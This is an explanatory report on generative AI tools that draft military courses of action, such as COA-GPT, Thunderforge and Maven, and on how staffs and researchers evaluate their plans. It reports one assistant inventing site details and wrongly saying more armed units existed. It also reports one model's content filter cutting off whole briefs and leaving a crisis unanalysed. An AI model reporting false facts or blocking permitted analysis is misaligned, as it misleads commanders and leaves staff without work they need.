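# Generative AI for Military Courses of Action: Existing Systems and How Their Plans Are Evaluated

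## What a course of action is and how a staff judges one

A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan for carrying out a military mission. It specifies which units do what, where, when and for what purpose. Suppose the mission is to seize an airport within three hours so that more troops can land there. One COA might be to drop paratroopers onto the runway, and another to land them a few kilometres away and attack from the side with weaker defences. The commander's staff, the officers who draft COAs and advise the commander on them, can take hours or days to draft them. Armed forces are now testing generative AI that drafts them in seconds, mostly using large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write responses to prompts.

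Those drafts are hard to evaluate. Units rarely carry out a plan as written, because the enemy reacts and the situation changes, and they never carry out the plans the commander rejected. Staffs faced this problem long before LLMs and have procedures for judging a plan before anyone carries it out. Evaluators of machine-written plans can use the same procedures, but the procedures' weaknesses will also affect their evaluations.

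### From mission to order

The US Army plans by the military decision-making process (MDMP). An older manual, the U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, already sets out its seven steps in order:

1. Receipt of mission. The staff takes in the order from higher headquarters, works out how much time it has, and sends subordinate units a first warning order so that they can start preparing.
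2. Mission analysis. The staff works out tasks, constraints, terrain, enemy and risks. Out of this come a problem statement, a mission statement and a list of assumptions, along with the criteria for comparing COAs later. The commander adds an intent and some planning guidance.
3. COA development. The staff produces one or more COAs, each as a sketch on a map and a written statement.
4. COA analysis. The staff steps through each COA against the enemy's likely moves. The product is a revised COA, a timetable that lines up the units' actions, and a list of decisions the commander may face on the way.
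5. COA comparison. The staff sets the surviving COAs against the criteria and arrives at a recommendation.
6. COA approval. The commander decides.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the chosen COA into an order detailed enough for subordinate units to act on.

US joint planning follows a similar sequence, as does NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which also has seven steps.

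Any mistakes a staff makes in mission analysis carry over into the COA. The Army's staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), gives the example of a commander who assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. That assumption rests on others about loading time, open ports and weather. An LLM that receives the finished mission analysis in its prompt starts with the same assumptions. Human staffs also vary a good deal in how well they plan, which affects any comparison with a machine. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, an introduction to a handbook from the Army's lessons-learned centre, reports that staffs do better at the combat training centres when they have practised the process beforehand. A claim that an LLM is as good as a human staff is therefore of little use unless it specifies which staff and how much time that staff had.

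### The five screening questions

A COA has to pass a screen before the staff spends time on it. *ATP 5-0.2-1* lists five questions, and a leader may throw out a COA for failing any of them:

- Feasible: can the force do it with the resources it has?
- Acceptable: is it worth the cost or risk?
- Suitable: does it solve the problem, and is it legal and ethical?
- Distinguishable: does it differ significantly from the other COAs?
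- Complete: does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish?

NATO has nearly the same list, with "exclusivity" in place of "distinguishable" and a demand that the COA follow allied doctrine.

The questions require different kinds of knowledge. A careful reader can tell from the written plan whether it is complete. Judging acceptability requires forecasting losses and then deciding how much the objective is worth, and two competent officers may agree on the forecast but disagree on the objective's worth. Distinguishability applies to the whole set of COAs. If a generator writes ten sound plans that all send the main attack up the same road, the commander effectively has one option.

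Feasibility is partly arithmetic about fuel, distance and time, but the staff also has to judge whether a force is strong enough for its task, and for that it starts from rules of thumb. The guide's table of historical minimum ratios, friendly to enemy, has 3 to 1 for a deliberate attack, 1 to 3 for a deliberate defence, 1 to 6 for a delaying action and 18 to 1 for the lead element of a penetration. The same guide calls combat power comparisons "subjective at best", since morale, leadership and the state of the equipment all affect them. If a COA falls short of the ratio, the staff can request more forces, weaken the enemy first, do the tasks one after another instead of all at once, or find out whether the commander will accept the risk somewhere less important. So a plan that looks infeasible on the numbers may pass after one revision, and a reviewer who simply marks it "fail" is being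 stricter than a staff would be.

### Staff wargaming

In step 4 the staff usually wargames each COA. Officers gather around a map or whiteboard with markers for friendly and enemy units and go through the operation in turns. For a brigade, each turn covers perhaps six to eight hours of fighting.

When friendly forces are attacking, the friendly side starts the turn by describing what each of its units does. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy, describes how the enemy reacts. The friendly side then describes its counteraction and may revise what it did earlier in the turn. The leader of the game decides what happened, often using a calculator that estimates casualties from each side's combat power, and otherwise relying on experience. A recorder writes the result into the timetable, and the next turn begins.

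Wargaming is slow, so a machine that could do some of the work is attractive. For a moderately trained staff, *ATP 5-0.2-1* allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and 30 for each later turn. A three-turn game therefore takes two to two and a half hours, and wargaming three COAs takes six to seven and a half. According to NATO, staffs should ideally test each COA against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy plan, which doubles the time. Staffs short of time cut the number of COAs or have a few senior officers talk through the critical moments.

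The wargame is a weak test of a plan because it is designed to improve the COA. The friendly side revises its moves after seeing the enemy's, while the guide instructs the intelligence officer, at least when the enemy is attacking, not to improve the enemy's plan in return. The guide also calls for the officers who wrote the COA to play it. It warns them against defending a plan because it is theirs, and suggests bringing in a red team, people trained to give an independent challenge. NATO's doctrine states that wargaming results "do not validate or invalidate a COA". The staff finds and repairs some of a COA's faults during the wargame but does not estimate its chance of success.

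### The weighted decision matrix

Several COAs may pass these tests, but the commander needs only one. *COA War Game*, a Marine Corps University training module, describes a second set of criteria for choosing among them. The commander selects these criteria, such as speed, a limit on casualties, or how easily the force can supply itself.

In the Army process, the staff proposes these criteria during mission analysis, before any COA exists, so that nobody can choose them to suit a favourite plan. Each criterion needs a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark, and a rule for whether higher or lower is better. In the guide's example, the benchmark for casualties is 136, and fewer is an advantage. The guide accepts "number of tanks attacking at the decisive point" as a criterion for mass but rejects "number of platoons" because it doesn't specify where, when, or what kind of platoon.

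A quantitative criterion can still mislead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives the example of the count of enemy dead, which the United States used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and only 2 per cent of American commanders in a later study considered the count an effective measure.

With criteria agreed, the staff scores each COA, multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up. Take two COAs scored from 1 to 3, where 3 is best:

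| | COA A | COA B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 |
| Low losses | 1 | 3 |
| Simplicity | 2 | 2 |
| Total with weights 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Total with weights 1, 2, 1 | 7 | 9 |

With equal weights, COAs A and B tie at 6. If a commander in a hurry doubles the weight on speed, A wins by 9 to 7, while B wins by the same margin if a commander who has to preserve the force doubles the weight on low losses. In this matrix, A's lead over B is twice the weight on speed minus twice the weight on low losses. The weight on simplicity doesn't affect the lead because both COAs score the same on it, and according to the guide, criteria that show no difference don't help the decision maker.

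Therefore, nobody can say which plan is better until someone sets the priorities. A researcher who scores machine-written COAs with fixed weights is setting the priorities, perhaps without noticing, and a system that ranks lower under those weights might rank higher under another commander's.

The matrix can also mislead because its totals don't show the size of the differences behind the scores. Scores of 3 and 1 for low losses might reflect a difference of twenty casualties or five hundred. The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) needed a change notice in April 2016 to correct errors in how to weight criteria. One easy mistake can occur when the staff ranks COAs with 1 as the best, so that the lowest total wins. Suppose COA A ranks first on the important criterion and second on the minor one, and COA B the reverse.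 Doubling the ranks on the important criterion gives A 4 and B 5, so A wins, as it should. But if an officer numbers the criteria by importance and uses those numbers as weights, the important criterion is multiplied by 1 and the minor one by 2. A then gets 5 and B gets 4, so B wrongly wins.

Comparing COAs also doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. The staff has to go back to the benchmark to judge that, because a COA with 300 expected casualties may beat one with 400 and still be far over the benchmark of 136.

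### What a language model does

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The probability of a token with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so a high temperature *T* evens out the odds and a very low one almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Suppose the text has reached "the main attack follows the" and the model gives "northern" 60 per cent and "southern" 40 per cent. Over many runs, about two in five will send the attack south, and the artillery, the reserve and the supply route will tend to go south too, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.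 The same prompt can therefore produce different COAs. Rewording the prompt also shifts the odds, and some services return varying text even at the lowest temperature because of small rounding differences in the computation. A COA from an LLM-based system such as COA-GPT, the experimental planner that Gallitelli takes as a case study, is thus one of many the system could have produced, and a fair test needs a good number of them. The basic procedure also doesn't use a map or a movement table. Newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers can connect them to route planners or simulators, but a fluent COA reads much the same with or without these additions.

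### Four things an evaluator might measure

Someone who reports that a machine wrote a good COA may mean that the document gives each unit a task and a purpose, that the sketch matches the text, and that the terms are correct. An expert can grade all of this from the document alone. These are also the qualities an LLM is best placed to imitate, because it learned from text.

A COA's feasibility does not depend on how well it is written. If 300 vehicles have to cross a bridge that carries 60 an hour, the crossing takes five hours, and a COA that allows only three is not feasible. To check feasibility, a staff needs facts from outside the document about the units, the ground and the law. Some published tests report a viability rate, the share of generated COAs that reviewers judge executable and tactically sound.

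A feasible plan can still lose, so a staff also judges its expected result, meaning how the operation would probably turn out across the enemy's possible responses. Estimating this requires a model of combat or an expert's forecast, and both have a poor record of capturing what decides battles. Gallitelli cites a 1988 publication of the US Congress on one of the more careful combat models of the Cold War. The publication concluded that neither that model nor any other quantitative method could predict the outcome of a real conflict, because leadership, morale and tactical skill are hard to measure.

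The last consideration is the COA's effect on the commander's decision, which may not match the quality of the plan. A mediocre COA that nobody adopts may still alert the commander to a risk the staff had missed. An excellent one adds nothing if the staff had already thought of it, and a bad but polished one may lead the commander away from a better option. Under NATO doctrine, the commander may adopt a COA whole, modify it, merge it with another or order a new one, so the final plan may use only part of the machine's draft. To measure the draft's effect, a researcher has to observe people planning with and without the tool, because the text of the COA doesn't show what they would otherwise have decided.

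## How a language model produces a course of action

COA-GPT is the easiest of these systems to follow from start to finish because its paper, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), includes the prompt along with the results. The system, built at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a long prompt to an off-the-shelf LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and passes the output to a simulator. It has no planning component of its own. Most later designs use the same parts in different arrangements.

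### One plan through COA-GPT

Part of the prompt stays the same for every mission. It gives the model the role of a commander's assistant, lists the two commands that a unit can receive, and sets out a template for the answer. It also includes a few lines of Army doctrine that list six forms of manoeuvre (envelopment, flank attack, frontal attack, infiltration, penetration and turning movement), four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks. These lines include almost no guidance on when to use each one.

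The rest of the prompt describes the case. In the published test, a US task force of 16 units has to cross a river, defeat 17 enemy units and seize an objective called Lion on the far side. Condensed, the input looks like this:

```
Mission:  cross from west to east over several bridges, destroy
          the enemy, seize OBJ Lion East (x: 200, y: 89)
Terrain:  river from north to south; bridge exits at Bobcat (75, 26),
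          Wolf (76, 128), Bear (81, 179) and Lion (82, 211)
Forces:   unit 4298113025: armour, friendly, at (12, 203)
          ... and one such entry for every other unit on both sides
```

The full prompt describes each unit in JSON, a text format of labelled fields that ordinary software can read. In a second version of the test, Goecks and Waytowich added a satellite image with the units marked on it and switched to a variant of GPT-4 that accepts images.

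The model answers within seconds, also in JSON. It writes a name for the COA, an overview of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. One of the published COAs is called Operation Multiple Bridges. Its overview has the force secure crossings at several points and then concentrate for the attack on Lion, with covering fire from the mechanised infantry. (The idea of using several bridges was already in the mission statement.) An order to the tank unit above could look like this:

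```
{"unit_id": 4298113025, "unit_type": "Armor",
 "command": "attack_move_unit(4298113025, 200, 89)"}
```

This command sends the unit to the objective and has it fight any enemies it meets on the way. The other command, engage_target_unit, sends a unit to attack a specific enemy unit.

COA-GPT's output covers every element of a COA except the "when". Each unit gets a single command at the start and follows it until the battle ends or someone issues a new COA, so the model cannot, for example, hold the tanks back until the infantry has taken a bridge. It doesn't choose routes either, because the command takes only a destination and the game engine finds the path.

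The template also requires the overview to explain why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five screening questions a staff asks. For feasibility, the model has to explain that the plan fits the available time, space and resources. It can't check this, because the input contains no deadline and the unit records don't list fuel, ammunition or speed. The model also had no other COA to compare with its own, because Goecks and Waytowich asked for one at a time in the test, although the template has room for several.

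Software then draws the commands on the map, with blue arrows for movement and red ones for attacks, and a person comments in plain English. The first comment in the test was "Make sure both our aviation units directly engage the enemy aviation unit." In the second, the person told the model to send only the scout unit to Bridge Bobcat and to split the remaining ground units into two groups to target the enemy's two artillery units. The model wrote a new COA after each comment. In the published example it followed both, and the second revision kept the air attack requested in the first comment.

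Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments on every course of action to keep the comparison fair, so the comments weren't responses to each particular plan. The comments also included a good deal of tactical direction. After two rounds, a person had decided the main targets and how to divide the force, and the model had turned those decisions into commands for individual units.

Once the human approves the COA, a program translates the commands into function calls for StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game with units modified to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. The game plays out the battle and returns a score. The best version's scores averaged 3.4 per cent below a human expert's. In this test the score didn't go back to the model for another revision.

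### Three later designs

COA-GPT does all its planning in a single conversation with one model. Most later systems split the work among agents, which are LLMs that each have their own role, instructions and tools. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) gives the usual reason: a single model that writes from beginning to end struggles to stay consistent and revisit its work, whereas specialised agents can divide a problem as a human team does.

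*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), from the simulation company CAE and the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, describes an assistant for a user guarding a secure site in a simulation. The user has five units: a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. At the start, OpenAI's o1, a slow reasoning model, takes about two minutes to write a plan for the whole scenario. When the simulation's event log changes, o1-mini, a lighter and faster model, reads the log and the plan and suggests a next step within about ten seconds. A third model, GPT-4o, answers the user's questions using the other two models' output.

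This spares the user a two-minute wait for advice when an intruder is at the gate. However, the overall plan never changes after the start. The lighter model adapts it to events, but if o1 has misunderstood the site, both other models work from that misunderstanding. The user can't easily notice the error because the full plan doesn't appear on the screen.

Two students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College instead divided the work among agents by staff role. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the system, which ran on a platform from the software company Palantir. The agents carried out mission analysis, the step before COA development, and did not write COAs. An "Overall" agent read the scenario documents, the manuals and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, constraints, assumptions, shortfalls and risks. An intelligence agent received only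 the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and assessed the terrain and the enemy's likely behaviour. A "Combined" agent, acting as executive officer, merged the results into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing COAs. A fourth agent turned everything into briefing slides.

The agents were faster than a student staff, but each handover between them can lose information. The briefing agent had no access to the original order, so it couldn't restore a constraint that an earlier agent had dropped. The finished brief had no risk assessment, which the article traces to gaps in the agents' instructions, which the students had generated with another LLM. An agent also sets the criteria for comparing COAs. Setting them before any COA exists is less of a safeguard if the same model writes the COAs too.

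Park, Shim and Kim (2026) present the most complete design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. It follows the doctrinal planning steps from mission analysis to the choice of a COA. The three work for South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the country's defence research agency. They did not build or test the system, and they leave validation by simulation to future work.

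In this design, an LLM extracts the tasks and the purpose from the higher headquarters' order. Other models process maps, images and sensor reports. A generative model then estimates where the unseen enemy units are, starting from the enemy's doctrine and adjusting for terrain and the units scouts have found. Further models produce several friendly COAs and run each one against the most likely enemy plan in an AI wargame. The commander gets a ranking of the COAs, with reasons for the ranking.

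The enemy map's use of solid lines for observed units and dashed lines for estimated ones is worth copying because it helps keep commanders from mistaking guesses for facts. Park and colleagues' claim that current AI can generate all possible COAs once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces is hard to believe. Even in COA-GPT's small scenario, there are 4<sup>14</sup>, or about 268 million, ways to assign each of the 14 ground units to one of four bridges, before considering timing. Any real system has to pick a few. The AI wargame would also learn from COAs that experts had selected as optimal, along with doctrine and historical data, so its estimated chance of success would partly measure how closely a plan resembles those experts already favor.

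### What each addition catches and what it misses

Developers can give the model doctrine in two ways. Goecks and Waytowich put a few lines of it permanently in the prompt, while the CAE/Dstl planner uses retrieval, in which software searches a store of US Army manuals for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Either way, the model gets the right vocabulary and procedures, and with retrieval an officer can look up the passage behind a recommendation. But the manuals don't contain details of a particular site, such as where its gate is. The CAE/Dstl assistant told one user that the main entrance was on the north side, next to the access road, although the simulated site has water to the north and the prompt contained only a general description of the site. At other times, the assistant replied that it didn't have this information. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters*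 (2026), about another exercise at the staff college, warns that models still produce plausible but false damage reports and enemy forecasts even when they have both the doctrine and the scenario documents.

Structured output makes some of these errors easy to catch. If a COA is a list of unit numbers and commands, a few lines of code can confirm that every unit has an order and that every unit exists. The CAE/Dstl assistant answered in free text and had no such check. When a user asked whether there were more armed units to send, it said yes, although its prompt listed only one.

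A well-formed command can still send a unit into an ambush, and the format itself can contain mistakes. The template that Goecks and Waytowich published includes two sample orders that break rules stated a few lines earlier in the same prompt, so a model that copied them would break those rules too. One uses a command, move_unit, that isn't one of the two allowed. The other is for an aircraft but gives the number of an infantry unit and leaves out the target's coordinates.

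Human feedback adds what the commander knows and wants. It can't remove an error that the commander doesn't notice, and a leading question can introduce a new one, as the question about armed units did. COA-GPT also writes a whole new COA after each comment, so it may change orders that nobody objected to. An officer who has checked the first version has to check the second one as well, or have software list the differences.

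COA-GPT uses a simulator to score the finished plan, whereas the CAE/Dstl assistant receives events from one while the user is working. That simulator did not supply the units' positions, so the assistant had to rank threats from their descriptions without knowing which unit was closest.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for planning air strikes that uses simulation at two points. One agent proposes routes, a second estimates the success, losses and time for each route with a quick forward simulation, and a third writes a timed list of actions for every aircraft. A rule-based program then checks the plan against hard limits such as ammunition and timing. If the plan fails, the program returns the violations to the planning agent, which repairs and resubmits it. Plans that pass go into a full simulation against an opponent that predicts where the aircraft are heading.

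To find out what each agent contributes, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the plans against a simpler opponent:

| Version | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One LLM writes the plan in one step | 72% |
| Without the route agent | 65% |
| Without the planning agent | 73% |
| Without the estimating agent | 77% |
| All three agents | 86% |

The full team did best, but none of the partial teams was clearly better than a single model. The paper's simulation protocol lists 100 repetitions. If each figure comes from 100 runs, chance could easily produce gaps of five or seven points, while a gap of 14 points is probably real. None of these comparisons isolates the rule-based checker, so the experiment can't show how much the repair loop adds, even though it is the part that deals most directly with impossible plans.

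The full simulation revealed problems that were not apparent in the written plans. An LLM that graded the text of seven plans ranked one of them fourth, but in the simulation that plan's aircraft suffered severe losses against the opponent, and it finished sixth. However, a simulator can only reveal dangers that someone has programmed into it, and this one uses a flat map with no altitude.

### Faults in older and newer models

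*Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (Schroder, Raskin and colleagues, 2025) gives a fair picture of the problems with models before the latest generation. The researchers adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to write COAs for a battalion, trained a model further on manuals and military documents, and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent outputs and was difficult to connect to other systems. Its most notable weakness was map graphics.

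LLMs have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones may no longer make these mistakes. The most useful test so far is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., October 2026), by a team mostly at the AI company Scale AI. *MA-Bench* tested twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on writing mission analyses for ten fictional crises. For each crisis, a model received ten to twelve staff documents, in which some reports were unconfirmed and some figures conflicted. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items in total, and another LLM used them to grade the analyses.

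The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. No human staff wrote a brief for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether models are worse at this than officers. Across all the models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in a single document, 49 per cent for points that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent for judgments not stated in the documents.

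At least 60 per cent of the failed items were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. In one scenario, a table in the documents names seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited that passage three times in a brief but wrote only of "willing regional partners", so an officer who had to call the embassies would not know which ones to call. Another of the model's briefs for the same scenario named all seven. Schroder and colleagues reported this kind of inconsistency, and it appears here in a much stronger model.

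More computing time helped little. Raising the reasoning effort of five models from low to high changed their scores by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief gets 1, and didn't always improve them. Some of the omissions come from the test's 3,000-word limit, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about 0.08 without it.

These results don't show that newer models have stopped inventing facts. The grading LLM was not given the source documents, so it would miss an invented bridge unless one of the items covered it. Some items do describe specific errors, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and the grader found three to five of these in the average brief. That count is uncertain, because in a small sample of the most serious errors, the grader found the error in 45 per cent of cases, while a majority of human planners found it in only 9 per cent. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues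 attribute the weak agreement to the confusing way these items were scored, and they corrected 13 of them before the main test.

The models did well on resource limits that were written down. They passed 72 per cent of the items on constraints and restraints but only 41 per cent of those on analysing forces and resources, where they had to work out what the available units could do. The second skill matters more for a COA, because an order may well list the number of landing craft but seldom specifies that they can't carry the whole force in one trip.

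There is less evidence on models ignoring rules. The CAE/Dstl planner had access to the scenario's configuration files, so a user could ask what would happen next and get an answer. Price and colleagues added an instruction forbidding this, and newer models followed it better than older ones. Denying the model access to the files would be safer. The newest models also have a problem that the older studies don't report. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence, including every brief for one of the crises, so a staff that relied on it would have had no analysis of that crisis.

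### Maps and space

Spatial reasoning is harder to judge because most tests avoid it or test it together with other things. MA-Bench, for example, uses only text. Officers who have tried the tools are sceptical. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, Colonel Ryan Bell of the 101st Airborne Division complains that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space".

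Part of the difficulty is how the map is given to the model. COA-GPT's terrain text gives the four bridges as pairs of numbers. Bridge Bobcat is the northernmost and has the lowest y value, so y increases towards the south, as it does on a computer screen but not on an ordinary map grid. The published text doesn't state this, so the model has to infer it from a remark that the objective, at y = 89, is in the top right corner. Before any human comments, the version that also received a satellite image did no better than the version with text alone.

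*Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tried to test map reading directly. The team, which includes both people who wrote COA-GPT, asked four models 60 questions about the maps, orders and spreadsheets of a training scenario. The models had to find and open the right files themselves. GPT-4o answered 58 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, only 22 per cent.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models reason about space. Each model had ten steps to open files, read them and answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often used up its steps describing what it was about to do. It got none of the 20 hardest questions right. GPT-4o got 15 of those right but only 8 of the 20 easiest. If map reading were the main obstacle, GPT-4o should have done worst on the questions that combine maps with other documents. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

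Huang and colleagues' simulator provides more recent, indirect evidence, since a plan there succeeds only if the aircraft find a way through the air defences. Plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much older DeepSeek-V3 each succeeded in 49 per cent of runs against the predictive opponent, while those from Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded in 3 per cent. Newer models were therefore not reliably better at this task, although the paper doesn't separate bad routes from bad timing or poor use of weapons. None of these studies tests the ability directly by giving a current model a real operational map and having it write a COA that depends on the terrain.

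Missing map graphics are a different fault, and probably an easier one to fix. The staff college's intelligence agent accurately described the terrain overlay and the enemy's positions in words, but it only gave instructions for drawing them, so a person had to do the drawing. COA-GPT had maps in 2024 because its output contained coordinates, which ordinary software used to draw the arrows. The same method could produce boundaries, phase lines and obstacles if the model supplied their coordinates. Someone would still need to check those coordinates, because the software would draw a phase line even if it were in the wrong place.

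## Systems that armed forces have built or tested

COA-GPT and the staff college's agents are small experiments. Far more soldiers use LLMs through larger programmes. Most of the demonstrated uses of those programmes are related tasks, such as matching weapons to targets or summarising reports, although vendors and news reports often describe them as AI that plans operations. Very few of their COAs are public.

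### What counts as generating a COA

The phrase "course of action" causes part of the confusion. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI command platform, for taking users from finding a target to "coming up with a course of action" and then acting on it. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS explains that the user selects a target that AI has detected and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, while an algorithm ranks the options. Stanley therefore seems to use "course of action" to mean the choice of a weapon for one target.

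A COA in the staff's sense has to specify whether to strike that target at all. Suppose a commander has one aircraft free when a scout reports a truck park. A matching tool can correctly report that the aircraft is in range, has enough fuel and could arrive in ten minutes. But if the ground attack at dawn depends on destroying a bridge, sending the aircraft to the truck park would damage the operation, and a good COA keeps it for the bridge.

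Other tools turn an approved COA into an order, play the enemy in a wargame, or look for weaknesses in a plan that people wrote. Some of these tasks take tactical judgment, but a good result on one is weak evidence of how well a tool would do the others, since an LLM could write a good order from a bad COA.

Many products combine several of these tasks, so the name of the product doesn't settle the matter. What matters is whether the software itself decided what several units would do, where, when and why. The main systems stood as follows in early December 2026:

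| System | Builder and users | Role in planning | Status | Public evidence on its COAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | US Army Research Laboratory; soldiers in experiments | Generates and compares COAs | Research testbed | Simulated battles from 2024 |
| Thunderforge | Scale AI and partners; Indo-Pacific and European Commands | Drafts and criticises plans, wargames COAs | Prototype in January; in use at both commands, according to October publicity | None known; one claim about mission analysis |
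| Donovan | Scale AI | Assistant that can propose COAs | Commercial product | A 2023 demonstration and a wargame |
| Maven, US version | Palantir; all US combatant commands | Mostly intelligence and targeting; can draft COAs | In wartime use | None known |
| Maven, NATO version | Palantir; Allied Command Operations | Known exercise uses are scripting and enemy responses | Cleared for NATO's classified network | None known |
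| CamoGPT and NIPRGPT | US military | General assistance, including comparing COAs | Army guidance on their use from 2025 | None known |
| CAE/Dstl assistant | CAE and Dstl | Advises one user during a simulation | Research prototype | A trial at one simulated site |

### COA-GPT at Fort Irwin

COA-GPT is the clearest example of a system that generates COAs. The Army Research Laboratory took it to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. The laboratory's announcement, the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), describes changes since the 2024 paper. Leaders at several levels of command can now show the agents what they want by drawing on a shared map, using an interface from the company Hyssos Tech. In the 2024 test, a person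 could only comment in words. A line on a map is harder to misread than "keep to the north", although the software still has to convert it into a form the model can use.

Researchers can also swap the testbed's components without rebuilding it, so the 2024 scores come from an earlier version. The announcement doesn't name the LLM that soldiers used in July.

The Army's press release also contains no results. It was published on 24 July, five days before the exercise ended, so it couldn't have reported the outcome, and a press release wouldn't normally include a viability rate. Its main claim is that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, which can only be true of the drafting. A staff that follows the Army's own timings still needs six hours or more to wargame three COAs, and a generator that produces ten adds to that work unless something else screens them first.

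The laboratory has worked on COA-GPT with the Army's command-and-control directorate for more than four years and still calls it a scientific platform. The laboratory's next research questions are how generative AI changes a planning staff's work and which skills planners will need.

### Thunderforge and Donovan

Thunderforge deals with planning on a much larger scale. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) lists the first intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a whole theatre and making strategic assessments. Scale AI provides the agents and Microsoft provides LLM technology. The defence company Anduril is building Scale AI's models into its Lattice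 software, which Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) describes as infrastructure for modelling and simulation.

Much of the work at this level is collecting facts. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, staff officers spend hundreds of hours collecting data from incompatible systems, including unit readiness, ammunition stocks and the loads that bridges and seaports can take. A plan's feasibility depends on these facts, so a system that collected them reliably would be valuable even if it never proposed a COA.

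It's less clear how far Thunderforge proposes COAs. DIU's solicitation asked for software that could summarise information, draft operations plans and orders, and wargame and compare COAs. It didn't list proposing COAs as a separate function, though a draft operations plan has to contain one. An IEEE Spectrum article, reposted by beSpacific as *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes agents that criticise war plans and flag weaknesses that human planners missed, which is closer to red-teaming than to planning.

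Scale AI, which sells such systems, makes the strongest claim. Its January 2026 white paper, *The Agentic Revolution in War*, promises "validated, confidence-bound" COAs from agents that work with physics-based simulations, but still counts the company's planning tool among prototype programmes. "Validated" is a strong word for a COA that has come through a simulation, since NATO doctrine rules out the term even for one that has come through a staff wargame.

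The record of use is short. Indo-Pacific Command planned to bring its Thunderforge work into Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The command tested some of the tools in a tabletop exercise that June. By October 2026, both commands were using the technology, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest from Newsroom America. The digest summarises Breaking Defense coverage that promotes a Scale AI e-book, so this claim may come from the vendor. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* also overstates the 36% figure by applying it to planning in general, when the digest gives it only for mission analysis.

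In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale AI a $500 million contract for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the size of one from September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The contract is good evidence of demand, but almost no evidence of the quality of the plans.

Donovan, another Scale AI product, has publicly produced something closer to a COA. *Integrated AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a demonstration from early 2023 in which an operator asked about ships behaving unusually in the Taiwan Strait. Donovan offered three COAs, which included sending a P-3 Orion patrol aircraft past the ships and deploying assets underwater. Thompson notes that most NATO navies are replacing the P-3 with a newer aircraft, so a planner would first have to check whether a P-3 was available. Planners have since used Donovan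 in a wargame, which is a better test than a demonstration because the vendor chooses what a demonstration shows.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven has far more users than the other planning systems here and has been used in war. Palantir built it on the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software that searched drone video for objects of interest. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. All the US combatant commands use it, and a March 2026 memo from the deputy defence secretary makes it a programme of record, which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

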